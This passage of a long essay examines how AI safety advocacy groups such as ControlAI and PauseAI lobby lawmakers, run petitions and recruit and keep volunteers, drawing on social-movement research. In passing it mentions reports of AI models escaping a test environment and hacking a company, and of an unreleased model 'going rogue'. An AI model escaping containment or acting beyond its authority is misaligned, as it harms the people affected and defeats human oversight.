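| Canada, to November 2026 | 1 | More than 200 briefings, reaching over 135 lawmakers | More than 40 |
| United States, to May 2026 | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | – |

The British and American figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, written by members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded. The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026), a first-year review by the man who runs ControlAI's work in Canada. ControlAI also has one staff member in Germany. Across all countries, it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*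 (Andrea, 2026).

These results are impressive for so few people. The Canadian representative has met nearly a third of the national parliament. In Britain, about half of the lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Emails from constituents account for only an estimated 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures, so the briefings produced most of them.

ControlAI's recruitment of British lawmakers has slowed so far, although the group expects its support to compound because each lawmaker who signs makes the next meeting a little easier to get. It began in Britain in December 2024 and passed 100 supporters a year later, as Friedman (2025) reported in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. It added roughly eight supporters a month in that first year and about five a month over the next five months. The easiest recruits may have signed first, or the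 staff may have turned from collecting signatures to using them.

Andrea describes the budget only as small compared with the scale of the problem. ControlAI has made a case for spending $50 million a year, which would make it a very different organization. One person can brief 135 lawmakers in a country where nobody else is raising the subject, but 50 more people might not each do as well.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP) who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In Canada, ControlAI's work led to parliamentary hearings at which its staff testified. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Britain and the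 United States. Sobel was behind the British bill, and more than 70 MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

That refusal matters because a British government with a majority largely decides which bills become law. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. ControlAI mostly reaches lawmakers outside the government, who can raise an issue but can rarely pass a law on it.

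Professional advocates may also need a large public following. The Big Ask, a British climate campaign, combined the two. Friends of the Earth launched it in 2005 to demand legally binding national climate targets, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the law three and a half years after the launch. ControlAI started from a harder position, since Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and most politicians already accepted that climate change was real.

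### Money in the 2026 elections

Advocates can also try to change who sits in the legislature. In the United States, they can do this through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It needs donors, a few strategists and an advertising agency, but no members.

Two networks of this kind fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company, represents the side of the industry that wants lighter rules. Public First, which was founded some months later to oppose it, supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it go to elections.

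*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks together spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. They then became much more cautious. A few days before the general election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the larger network was mostly backing candidates in safe seats. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become.

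Money quickly made AI an issue in a few primaries but bought little influence over which party would control Congress. The effect on legislation will be hard to measure. Committees like these hope that lawmakers who see a colleague attacked will change their votes to avoid the same treatment, but nobody records which votes change for that reason. Relying on money from an AI company also poses a problem for AI safety advocates, because the company's interests may not always match theirs.

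Some of the money pays for persuasion outside elections. In July 2026 Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm, announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The leaders of the climate campaign counted on Republican senators, but in the end none would support the bill. That is a good argument for seeking conservative support early, while worry about AI still crosses party lines.

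### When to choose this form

A professional group without members is the right choice when a few officials will soon make a decision and most of them have not taken a side. ControlAI's first year in Britain fits this description. Few lawmakers had heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and no organized group of voters was telling them to reject it. This structure also suits work that needs continuous expert attention, such as drafting amendments or following how a regulator applies a law. It requires donors who will fund the group for several years, preferably enough of them that the group can survive losing one.

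A professional group without members is a poor choice on its own when its demand would cost a powerful industry a great deal and lawmakers expect to be punished for supporting it. Better information will not remove that fear. The group needs allies who can bring voters, and it should find them well before the vote, as the health campaign did.

One sign of failure is that a group gains support only for easy requests. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's British statement by May 2026, but only 11 co-sponsored the emergency amendment, and some of those 11 may not have signed the statement. The letter to Burnham, signed by more than 70 members of the two houses, is a better sign because its signatories asked for something the government opposed. A group should track how many supporters take a second, harder step, and worry if that number stays flat while the total number of meetings rises.

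Another risk is that the group keeps weakening its demand while its negotiating partners give up nothing, as Skocpol says happened in the climate partnership. Staff can miss this because each concession seems to keep the talks going. It helps to write down in advance which concessions would make the law not worth having.

Advocacy groups can also lose many of their supporters in an election. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group that spent 15 years recruiting Conservative lawmakers, went from more than 130 of them to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less vulnerable because its supporters come from several parties and nearly half of those at Westminster are peers, who do not face voters.

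Losing one employee can do similar damage. In Canada, a single ControlAI employee has built relationships with more than 135 lawmakers, and if he left, his successor might have to rebuild many of them. Sending a second person to the important meetings would mean fewer briefings, but those lawmakers would already know someone else at ControlAI if he left.

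## Mobilizing people online

ControlAI's staff can explain AI risk to a lawmaker, but they can't show by themselves that voters care about it. Mobilizing people online is the cheapest way to try to show this. The group usually asks people to act while an alarming story is in the news, and it keeps their contact details so that it can ask again.

The American progressive group MoveOn began as an online petition in September 1998, as Congress moved toward impeaching President Clinton. The petition, started by the software entrepreneurs Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, asked Congress to censure Clinton and move on to other matters. Hundreds of thousands of people signed. The House impeached Clinton anyway, but Blades and Boyd kept the signers' email addresses and used them to raise money against lawmakers who had voted for impeachment, and later to organize opposition to the Iraq War.

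Most online campaigns still follow these steps. A current example is Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. They ask viewers to sign a two-sentence statement calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. Signers give an email address and a postcode so that the organizers can send each signature to the signer's representative, and then get a link to further actions. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the fall of 2026.

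Signers usually get the next request immediately, while they are still interested. *Push for congressional regulation of AI* is a petition on Resistbot, a service that lets people write to officials by text message. Signers can invite friends, print a poster, join an online chat, or pay to promote the petition to other users, at about $10 for 160 people. Reaching people cheaply doesn't guarantee that they will respond, though. A user started the petition on September 30, 2026, and that autumn it had 135 signatures toward a goal of 250.

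Online campaigns have little time to catch on. *Modeling the Rise in Internet-Based Petitions* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts) tracked about 20,000 petitions to the British government hourly. Over 99 percent never reached the 10,000 signatures needed for an official reply. A petition's ability to attract new signers had almost vanished after ten hours, and its outcome was practically settled within a day.

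Organizers therefore watch the news closely. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. News of an unreleased OpenAI model "going rogue" had appeared the week before. The day after the employees' statement, one advocate urged Americans to email Congress while both stories were fresh. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system for such moments and first used it when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

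### Sharing instead of joining

Older theories had trouble explaining why so many people take part without belonging to an organization. In a large group, each person is tempted to let others do the work, so organizations had to recruit members, give them a shared identity and press them to act. In *The Logic of Connective Action*, a 2012 article, the political scientists Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued that digital media had created another way to mobilize people, which they called connective action. People take up an idea that is easy to adapt, add their own reasons or pictures, and pass it to friends who do the same. Self-expression is part of the reward, so organizers have less need to press people, and participants don't have to share an ideology.

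Organizations support some connective action. Before the 2009 G20 summit in London, Put People First, a coalition of more than 160 groups, invited visitors to its website to write their own messages to the leaders. About 35,000 people joined its march. Other crowds limit the involvement of organizations. In Spain's mass protests of May 2011, only 13 percent of the organizations that participants named as important offered any form of membership.

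Team Human belongs with the London coalition. Its creators all signed the same two sentences, but for different reasons. One cites AI models that escaped a test environment and hacked a company, another cites AI's effect on the environment and the loss of critical thinking, and a third cites misinformation. This breadth attracts people who would never join a group about human extinction, but it also leaves unclear what would satisfy them. If Congress passed only a strict law on deepfakes, some signers might think that was enough, and the group has no meeting where they could all argue about it.

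### Fast crowds and lasting lists

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compares the 1963 March on Washington with later protests that formed online. The march's organizers, many of whom had worked together in earlier campaigns, spent months arranging buses, food, sound equipment and speakers. This slow work taught them to make decisions, settle quarrels and trust one another. A crowd that gathers through social media can skip this work and so misses the training it provides. It then tends to repeat the tactic that first brought it together because it has no accepted way to choose another, which Tufekci calls a tactical freeze and considers a serious weakness.

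In Istanbul in 2013, protesters occupied Gezi Park to stop the government from building on it. When the government offered talks, they had no agreed way to choose negotiators or answer an offer, and police cleared the park soon afterward. Tufekci also thinks that officials have learned to discount large crowds. In 1963, a march of a quarter of a million people was evidence of an organization that could do much more, but a march of that size today may show only that a message spread well.

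David Karpf, who studies political communication, was more hopeful in *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), arguing that the internet had produced a new kind of durable organization with a small staff and a very large email list. MoveOn had around five million people on its list at the time, a few dozen staff and no central office. It counted everyone on the list as a member, whereas older groups usually counted people who paid dues. Because sending another email costs almost nothing, MoveOn can take up whatever issue its supporters care about that week. Its staff test different messages on small random samples of the list and send the most successful one to everyone else.

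Tufekci and Karpf disagree less than they seem to. Tufekci mostly describes crowds that nobody runs, while MoveOn has staff who can change tactics in an afternoon. MoveOn has also lasted, and in 2025, 27 years after its first petition, it helped organize the nationwide No Kings protests against President Trump. But the staff gain most of the experience. Mobilizing people differs from organizing them in this respect, since someone who has signed fifty MoveOn petitions may never have chaired a meeting or persuaded a neighbor.

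MoveOn's success is also weak evidence of how the average petition performs, because MoveOn is one of the groups that survived. Democracy for America, another group Karpf studied, has since closed. MoveOn lasted partly because it could write to its list about another issue when interest in one faded. A group that works only on AI can't switch to health care or immigration when its supporters do, so it needs another way to keep them through months when AI is out of the news.

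### What the emails achieve

PauseAI's *Take action* tells supporters that emails to politicians are "completely overpowered," meaning far more effective than such a small effort should be. PauseAI's *Email Builder*, a web app that helps people write these emails, argues that they reach people who don't already worry about AI and help make the worry common knowledge, so that politicians know that others know about it too.

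In a 2010 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, staff rated form emails as less likely to influence an undecided lawmaker than constituent visits or individually written emails. Almost all said a visit from constituents would have at least some influence, and nearly nine in ten said the same of individually written emails. Only about half said so of form emails, and about 1 percent thought form emails would have a lot of influence.

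Staff may misjudge what sways legislators, so experiments are better evidence. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, by Daniel Bergan, reports an experiment in New Hampshire in which health groups asked their members to email randomly chosen state legislators about a bill for smoke-free workplaces. Support on a key vote was roughly 20 percentage points higher among those legislators than among the rest. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole found that phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 points.

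These large effects came under favorable conditions. A member of the New Hampshire House represents only a few thousand people and has little staff, so even a handful of emails gets noticed. Both bills were also close to a vote. A member of Congress represents more than 700,000 people and receives mail on a wide range of issues. For AI, the New Hampshire result is a good reason to write to state legislators when a bill is pending, but a weaker reason to send Congress a general appeal for caution.

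ControlAI's *Mail your MP* lets people in Britain enter a postcode and have the group post a paper letter to their member of Parliament. But constituents' emails led to only a few of ControlAI's British signatures. That count may understate the emails' value, since a lawmaker who has heard from voters might be more willing to accept a briefing. ControlAI could check whether lawmakers whose constituents send many letters agree to meet more often than those whose constituents send few.

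AI has also made the old advice to "personalize your email" less useful. In 2010, unusual wording showed that a constituent had spent time on a letter. Now software can produce ten thousand different letters as easily as one, so staff will probably give less weight to the wording. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, for instance, drafts a message around the topics a user selects, gives the user a chance to edit it, and sends it. A phone call or a visit still takes effort. PauseAI US, which is separate from the international federation, reports more than 5,000 calls and emails and 194 meetings with lawmakers. The meetings may well be more valuable, despite being far fewer.

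### How fast a list goes quiet

Even a large email list may produce so few messages that a single lawmaker barely notices them. M+R, a consulting firm that publishes yearly benchmarks for American nonprofits, has generally found that only a few percent of recipients take the action requested in an advocacy email. If a group has 100,000 American supporters and 2 percent respond, they send 2,000 emails, an average of fewer than five for each district in the House of Representatives.

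Few studies follow the same supporters over time. *The Structure of Online Activism*, by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich, did so using the records of a Facebook group against the mass killings in Darfur, which had more than a million members. About 72 percent of members recruited nobody, and 99.8 percent never gave money through the group. Of those who did give, about 95 percent gave only once. The records don't show what members did elsewhere, and some may have marched or written to Congress.

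Many people sign because they sincerely agree and have a minute to spare, but they may not want to do more. It is therefore a mistake to count every signer as a volunteer.

### What the AI campaigns left behind

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the best-known AI petition, an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company paused, but the letter made it respectable to discuss a pause in public, and Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI soon afterward, starting with a server on the chat service Discord. A few people had to build that organization separately from the petition, by running weekly calls and training volunteers.

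The letter also showed that a name on a web form is weak evidence that the person signed, because early versions of the list included people who had never signed, among them China's president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute describes several checks for an open letter on its website, including email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, made a simpler demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on October 22, 2025, and said the signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center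 for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and almost 65,000 had signed by the Institute's own newsletter for that month.

It is unclear how many people have signed since, because the Institute's website gives two totals. The statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, which would mean that about nine-tenths of them came in the first month, but the Institute lists 134,015 elsewhere on the site. A parallel petition run by the campaign group Eko may explain the difference. On launch day, plex (2025) guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Eko's signatures counted toward the total and were checked less. If the larger number is right, signatures roughly doubled after the first month.

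Neither total measures how many signers would do more than sign. The Institute's newsletter has more than 60,000 subscribers, but it already had that many in the month of the launch, and there is no public count of how many signers subscribed. The statement remains available for others to use, and Team Human cites it in support of its own demand. It may also have helped the British and American bills to ban superintelligence by showing that the idea had supporters on the left and right, though lobbying and events played a part too.

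*Pacing the Frontier* was different because its value came from who signed it. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Such people are hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. Because the campaign depends on its 1,171 insiders, it doesn't need 100,000 supporters from the general public, although it may need them later if governments do nothing.

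PauseAI, a federation of national chapters, has a tool called Activoice that lets people send personalized emails to their representatives in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. In the first campaign, before the 2026 AI summit in India, twelve chapters generated thousands of emails across fourteen countries, and PauseAI was able to track participation for the first time. Activoice gives PauseAI more to build on than a bare petition would, because someone in Lyon who sends an email can then hear about a meeting in Lyon.

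The French chapter combined an estimated 1,000 or more emails with a public survey, demonstrations in three cities and more than seventy personal testimonies about AI and jobs, so supporters who wanted to do more than send an email had other ways to help. The bottleneck may be in bringing in new volunteers. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI, more than the federation can take in. More emails will not help much if nobody has time to call the people who send them.

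Firebell, the membership group that Grace proposed in November 2026, would make recruiting others its members' main activity. After endorsing its statement, members would "make noise." They might talk to relatives at Thanksgiving, ring bells across a city at eight each evening, or ring them outside AI laboratories when a company takes a more dangerous step. Grace is also considering leaderboards of the members who recruit the most people. Having a single statement would help keep the message from drifting. Friends are also probably better recruiters than advertisements.

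It is too early to judge Firebell's lasting effects, as Grace had not yet settled the wording of the statement. Members could vote on guides to making noise, but the proposal doesn't explain how they would decide what to demand from a government once it had heard them, a gap Tufekci would recognize. Leaderboards could also reward people for signing up friends who never return. Counting only recruits who later do something themselves would help.

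### Testing whether a list is an asset

The size of a group's list is less informative than the share of people who act twice, the share who meet others in person, and the share who recruit someone. The figures below are invented, but they show why list size is misleading.

| Within a year of signing | List A (100,000 people) | List B (8,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Took a second action | 2,000 (2%) | 1,200 (15%) |
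| Came to an event or meeting | 100 (0.1%) | 320 (4%) |
| Recruited someone who also acted | 500 (0.5%) | 640 (8%) |

List A is better for a mass petition, but List B is far better for starting chapters and costs less to maintain. A funder who paid per name would have given List A more than twelve times as much as List B.

To get accurate figures, the group should track everyone who signed in a given month, including those who have since unsubscribed. It should count a second action only if it comes on a different day and in response to a new request, because many people who click "share" on the thank-you page are still completing the first action. Organizers can track meeting attendance by matching sign-in sheets to the email list. Personal invitation links show who recruited whom.

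Even people on a weak email list will respond after a frightening news story, so the most informative test of a list's strength is a modest request in a quiet month. A group can test whether its emails bring in people who otherwise wouldn't attend by leaving a random tenth of the list uninvited and comparing attendance rates.

Recruitment figures also show whether a list can grow on its own. If every 100 members bring in 8 active recruits, and those recruits bring in others at the same rate, the original 100 will eventually grow to about 109. To grow much beyond that, the group needs more news coverage, advertising or help from well-known people. Growth sustains itself only when each member brings in at least one other on average, and very few lists stay close to that rate for long.

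A weak result is useful if it changes what the group does next. If many people act twice but few attend anything, the group may have a good email network but no basis for local chapters. If people attend once and don't return, the problem is more likely the meeting than the mailing list. If almost nobody responds in a quiet month, the group should still keep the addresses for an emergency, since storing them costs little, but it should not tell a lawmaker that it speaks for everyone on the list.

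## Recruiting volunteers and keeping them

Running a chapter takes several evenings a month, far more time than signing a petition. PauseAI US, for example, asks the volunteers who lead its local groups for 5 to 10 hours a week. An organizer with a large email list still has to learn which people on it will turn up and what will make them come back.

### Most people come with someone they know

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson studied how people first encountered the movements they joined. They reviewed earlier studies and added their own data, including members' testimonies in the newspaper of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement then growing in the United States. About four-fifths of these members had come in through a friend, relative or acquaintance. Most of the others had met a recruiter in a public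 place, and hardly any had responded to the mass media.

The Hare Krishna movement was an exception, since it found most of its recruits among strangers. Snow and colleagues thought this was because it expected members to give up their outside ties. Someone who lives in a commune and no longer sees old friends has few people to invite. An AI group that takes up so much of its volunteers' time that they lose touch with their friends could also leave them with few people to recruit.

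But counting how members arrived leaves out everyone who had a friend in the movement and never joined. The sociologist Doug McAdam found a better comparison in the records of Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that brought about a thousand volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to Mississippi. They helped Black residents register to vote and taught in temporary schools. The work was dangerous. Three activists disappeared in June, while some volunteers were still in training, and searchers later found their bodies.

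McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) used surviving application forms to compare 720 Freedom Summer volunteers with 241 applicants who withdrew before the summer. The form had asked applicants to name people they wanted the project to keep informed about their summer, so McAdam could see which applicants knew each other.

The applicants who went belonged to more organizations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants than those who stayed home. Strength of belief made little difference among applicants, because all of them had cared enough to apply. Belief may still explain who applied.

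McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the same applicants in 1993 and found that neither a close friend in the project nor membership in many organizations predicted participation by itself. Participation depended on whether the person's ties supported an identity that was important to them and fitted the project. For instance, a student who wanted to go as a committed Christian was more likely to go if other people at church approved.

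Activists may also choose friends who are already activists, which would make friends look more influential than they are. Evidence from American colleges in the era of student protest suggests that at least some of the influence is real. First-year students were more likely to protest if many of their classmates had arrived expecting to protest, even after allowing for the similarity of the students each college admitted. The odds of protesting were almost twice as high at a college with many such classmates as at one with few. The effect also held for students who had not expected to protest themselves.

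Volunteering for an AI group is rarely dangerous, so having a friend along probably matters less than it did in Mississippi. It may matter more for speaking at a protest than for sending an email. PauseAI's guide for local organizers suggests starting with friends, classmates and coworkers, and inviting them to a specific meeting at a specific time. This is good advice, and it would be easy to also ask people to come in pairs.

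However, if a chapter recruits only through friends and its first five members are software engineers, the next ten may be too, and a lawmaker will notice when every visitor works in technology. The guide also recommends approaching unions, environmental groups and college classes. McAdam's results support this, since people who already belonged to organizations were more likely to follow through. A union member who brings three colleagues gives a chapter new contacts and a group that already knows how to work together.

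### What happens to a new volunteer

Getting people to a first meeting does little good if they never come back. *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, examines why some chapters of an organization keep many people active while others do not. Han studied two national American associations, one environmental and one made up of doctors interested in health policy. She matched chapters with high and low engagement and used observation, interviews and surveys to compare how they worked.

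The less active chapters often depended on what Han calls lone wolves, knowledgeable people who wrote reports or comments on regulations, usually alone, and left other members with little to do. The most active chapters combined mobilizing (getting many people to take an action) with organizing (training people to lead others).

Suppose Maria tells her local AI group that she would like to help with a public talk. If the group only mobilizes volunteers, it sends her a sign-up link. She hands out leaflets for an hour, and a week later she gets an email about the next event. Nobody in the group has learned why she came or whether she could do anything harder.

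A group that also organizes begins with a conversation. An organizer meets Maria for coffee, asks what worries her about AI, and learns that she used to run a school fair. Maria and two other volunteers then take charge of bringing thirty people to the talk and decide together how to do it. Afterward the organizer goes over what worked and asks Maria to help the next newcomer. In the most active chapters, Han saw leaders build relationships, give people real responsibility for work they had to do together, and coach them through it.

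This takes much longer than sending an email, so it suits a long campaign better than a vote two weeks away. Maria might also bring only eight people, and the organizer would sometimes have to let that happen.

PauseAI's guide already includes much of what Han recommends. It tells leaders to meet each new volunteer individually, learn what the person enjoys and agree on a role. It also tells them to end each group meeting by having everyone say what they will do before the next one. The sample roles include a media coordinator, a coalition builder, an events planner and someone who handles contact with Congress. Each role is for one person, and a media coordinator who writes every letter to the newspaper is close to becoming a lone wolf. To prevent this, the guide asks the coordinator to encourage others to write, but giving two people the job would be safer.

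### Evidence from the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, an American environmental federation founded in 1892, offers a larger sample. Its volunteers elect committees to run state chapters and smaller local groups. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) uses surveys of these local bodies and their leaders to examine why some were more effective than others. The study's telephone interviews covered 368 committees, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

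Andrews and colleagues measured effectiveness in three ways: public recognition, the engagement of ordinary members and the development of leaders. They checked how closely each outcome tracked a group's resources, local setting and leaders' practices. Money and a favorable setting helped modestly, but leaders' practices explained far more of the variation. Groups did better across the outcomes when they had more committed activists, built organizational capacity and ran strong programs.

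A second analysis, *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, by Han, Andrews and colleagues, used data from 2003 on 226 of the club's local bodies. Those with more skilled and committed leaders had a larger political presence. This bears directly on political leverage, though being visible in local politics is not the same as changing a law.

Matthew Baggetta, Han and Kenneth Andrews then asked what makes leaders themselves give more time. Their *Leading Associations* (2013) covered more than 1,600 of the club's volunteer leaders. Personal circumstances and the committee a person served on both mattered. Leaders gave more hours when their committee worked as a team, shared the work more evenly and spent a smaller part of its time in meetings.

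Leaders of a voluntary group can't use pay to motivate people, as Andrews pointed out in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes Civic Associations Work*. Interesting work and loyalty to colleagues have to provide much of the motivation that a salary provides elsewhere. Lisa Renstrom, a former president of the Sierra Club, told the same magazine that the club's decision to invest in finding and training leaders was a "monumental shift" with lasting results.

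Some of those skills are useful outside the club. *Learning Civic Leadership* (Baggetta, Lim and colleagues, 2012) opens with Michael McGinn, a former Sierra Club leader in Washington State and a political novice who defeated Seattle's well-known mayor in 2009. An AI federation might gain a friendly officeholder this way, but it would lose an experienced volunteer.

### What these comparisons cannot show

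All of this research except Han's experiments, described below, compares groups that already differed. A chapter might have many active members because its leader trains them well, or it might have attracted a good leader because it already had many active members. Adjusting for local income or education does not remove this problem, because researchers can't measure everything that makes a town easy to organize.

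The Sierra Club surveys have other limits. They took place around one point in time, so they can't show whether a group's practices came before its success. Leaders who feel that their group is doing well may also describe their habits more generously. Groups that had already collapsed could not answer. The club was also more than a century old, with a famous name and outings that people enjoy for their own sake, advantages that a new AI chapter doesn't have.

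Experiments give firmer evidence on the narrower question of what gets people to act on a particular request. In *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), Han reported three field experiments in which associations varied how personally they approached people. People were more likely to sign a petition, recruit others or attend a meeting when the approach put more emphasis on relationships. The experiments did not follow volunteers for years.

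PauseAI could run a longer test fairly easily, since some of its 200 or so monthly applicants have to wait anyway. It could choose by lottery which applicants get a personal conversation within a week, and count how many in each group are active six months later. Two months of applications would provide about 200 people per group. If 30 percent of those who had the conversation were still active, compared with 20 percent of those who waited, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The lottery would also be a fair way to allocate a limited number of conversations.

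### Citizens' Climate Lobby

Citizens' Climate Lobby is one example of a group with a routine for beginners. Marshall Saunders, a real estate broker in California, founded it in 2007 to persuade Congress to put a fee on carbon and return the money to households. He had volunteered for RESULTS, an anti-poverty group that trains ordinary citizens to lobby, and borrowed many of its methods.

A newcomer usually begins with an introductory session, takes basic advocacy training, and joins a local chapter. Chapters meet monthly. The national organization supplies a speaker, suggested actions, and short exercises in which members practice explaining one point about climate policy aloud. A new leader therefore doesn't have to invent a program every month, and a member who moves to another city finds a familiar meeting there.

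Volunteers also learn to divide up the roles in a meeting with a lawmaker. One person leads, another thanks the lawmaker for something specific, a third makes the request, and others take notes or watch the time. Someone too nervous to argue about carbon prices can take notes, see how the meeting goes and ask for a bigger part next time. Dividing the roles also helps skilled people. At a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, one participant found that meetings with congressional staff went best when one visitor explained the technology and another the policy.

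Citizens' Climate Lobby has kept going for almost two decades without winning its main demand, which suggests that many volunteers find the work worth doing in itself. This is only indirect evidence of retention. The group has publicized its numbers of chapters, supporters and meetings, but it does not appear to have published a retention rate, so an AI group that copies its routine should measure retention itself. An AI group should also expect to retrain its volunteers, because the facts about AI change every few months, while the carbon fee proposal has stayed much the same for years.

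### How PauseAI starts groups

PauseAI aims to have each organizer train others, so that growth does not depend on hiring. Its German chapter founds local groups in a series of steps:

1. A possible leader comes forward from among the volunteers, or the chapter finds one through local groups interested in AI safety or effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).
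2. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans a first event with people in that city.
3. This volunteer travels there and helps them hand out flyers and publicize the event online.
4. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter begins tracking its results.
5. The chapter offers topics and activities for later meetings, and makes sure that the group could continue if its leader had to leave.

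The visit resembles the work of the Swedish party agitators a century ago. The last step guards against the loss of a key volunteer, which ended some of PauseAI's early groups. The weak point is the full-time volunteer, who could become a bottleneck or burn out. A second person who has watched one launch and run another would make the whole arrangement more reliable. (Whether to pay such people is partly a question of money.)

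PauseAI also holds training conferences. PauseCon Brussels, in February 2026, brought together about eighty people from fifteen countries. Within weeks, attendees founded PauseAI Belgium, organized the largest AI safety events held in Czechia that year, and began a project in which volunteer lawyers explore lawsuits over governments' neglect of AI risk. PauseAI Germany gained another full-time organizer.

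The new chapters and projects are a lot for one conference to lead to, and they are better evidence than a satisfaction survey. Some of this might have happened anyway, because people who travel to Brussels to learn organizing are already unusually keen. PauseAI could check on all eighty attendees after a year, including those who started nothing. If even ten of them were leading something they had not led before, the conference would look like a good use of money.

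Newcomers also need something to do between events. The British chapter has built an online platform where volunteers can see projects, claim a clearly defined task and record what they have done. This suits someone with two free hours on a Sunday who doesn't want to wait for the next meeting. It can't replace the first conversation, though, because a person still has to ask volunteers why they have gone quiet.

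### Why activists leave

Many volunteers leave for ordinary reasons, such as a new job, a baby or a move. Others burn out, which psychologists usually describe as a mixture of exhaustion, growing cynicism and a feeling that one's work achieves nothing.

Paul Gorski and several colleagues have interviewed American activists who burned out, including 17 in the animal rights movement and 30 who worked for racial justice. The activists described long hours and the distress of constantly thinking about suffering. Many also blamed their movements, describing bitter quarrels between activists and a culture in which people felt guilty about resting while others were in danger.

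These interviews show what burnout feels like, but not how common it is. They also lack a comparison with activists who stayed. If those activists worked just as many hours, long hours alone could not explain the departures.

Contretemps' *Compte-rendu : "Freedom Summer. Luttes pour les droits civiques", de Doug McAdam*, a French review of McAdam's book on the Freedom Summer project, reports that many volunteers were physically and emotionally exhausted by the end of the summer. Yet two decades later, in the 1980s, 70 percent of the volunteers belonged to a political organization, compared with 50 percent of the applicants who had withdrawn. The two best predictors of a volunteer's later activism were how many fellow volunteers he or she was still in touch with in 1970 and how radical he or she had become by the end of the summer.

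People who planned to remain activists may have made more effort to keep those friends, so the friendships may be partly a result of commitment. An organization can also harm the volunteers it keeps. Only half of the former volunteers were married at the time of the survey, compared with 72 percent of those who had withdrawn, and the volunteers were twice as likely to be unemployed.

*Patterns of Protest* (2012), Catherine Corrigall-Brown's study of Americans' activism over several decades, found that many people stop participating and later return, sometimes to a different cause. A chapter that treats someone's departure as a betrayal makes a return less likely. It could instead offer a break with an end date, and have a friend call when the break is over.

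AI advocates face the added pressure of urgency, since someone who believes humanity has three years to prevent a catastrophe will find it hard to take a month off. A rota might help more than telling that person to relax, because it shows that the work will continue in their absence. In its guide, PauseAI asks new organizers to decide how many hours a week they want to give, and it recommends shared meals and game nights. Chapters will probably never hold these events if they wait until the urgent work is finished.

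### What better retention is worth

To estimate how much retention matters, suppose that 50 of PauseAI's roughly 200 monthly applicants become active. The figure of 50 and the loss rates below are assumptions, since PauseAI has not published real ones.

If 50 volunteers join each month and a fixed share of active volunteers leaves, the total grows until monthly losses equal the 50 arrivals. It then levels off at 50 divided by the monthly loss rate, which is 500 volunteers at a 10 percent loss rate and about 1,670 at 3 percent.

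| Active volunteers, starting from none | 10% leave each month | 3% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 359 | 510 |
| After 3 years | 489 | 1,110 |
| After 5 years | 499 | 1,399 |
| Eventually | 500 | 1,667 |
| Share of volunteers who remain after a year | 28% | 69% |

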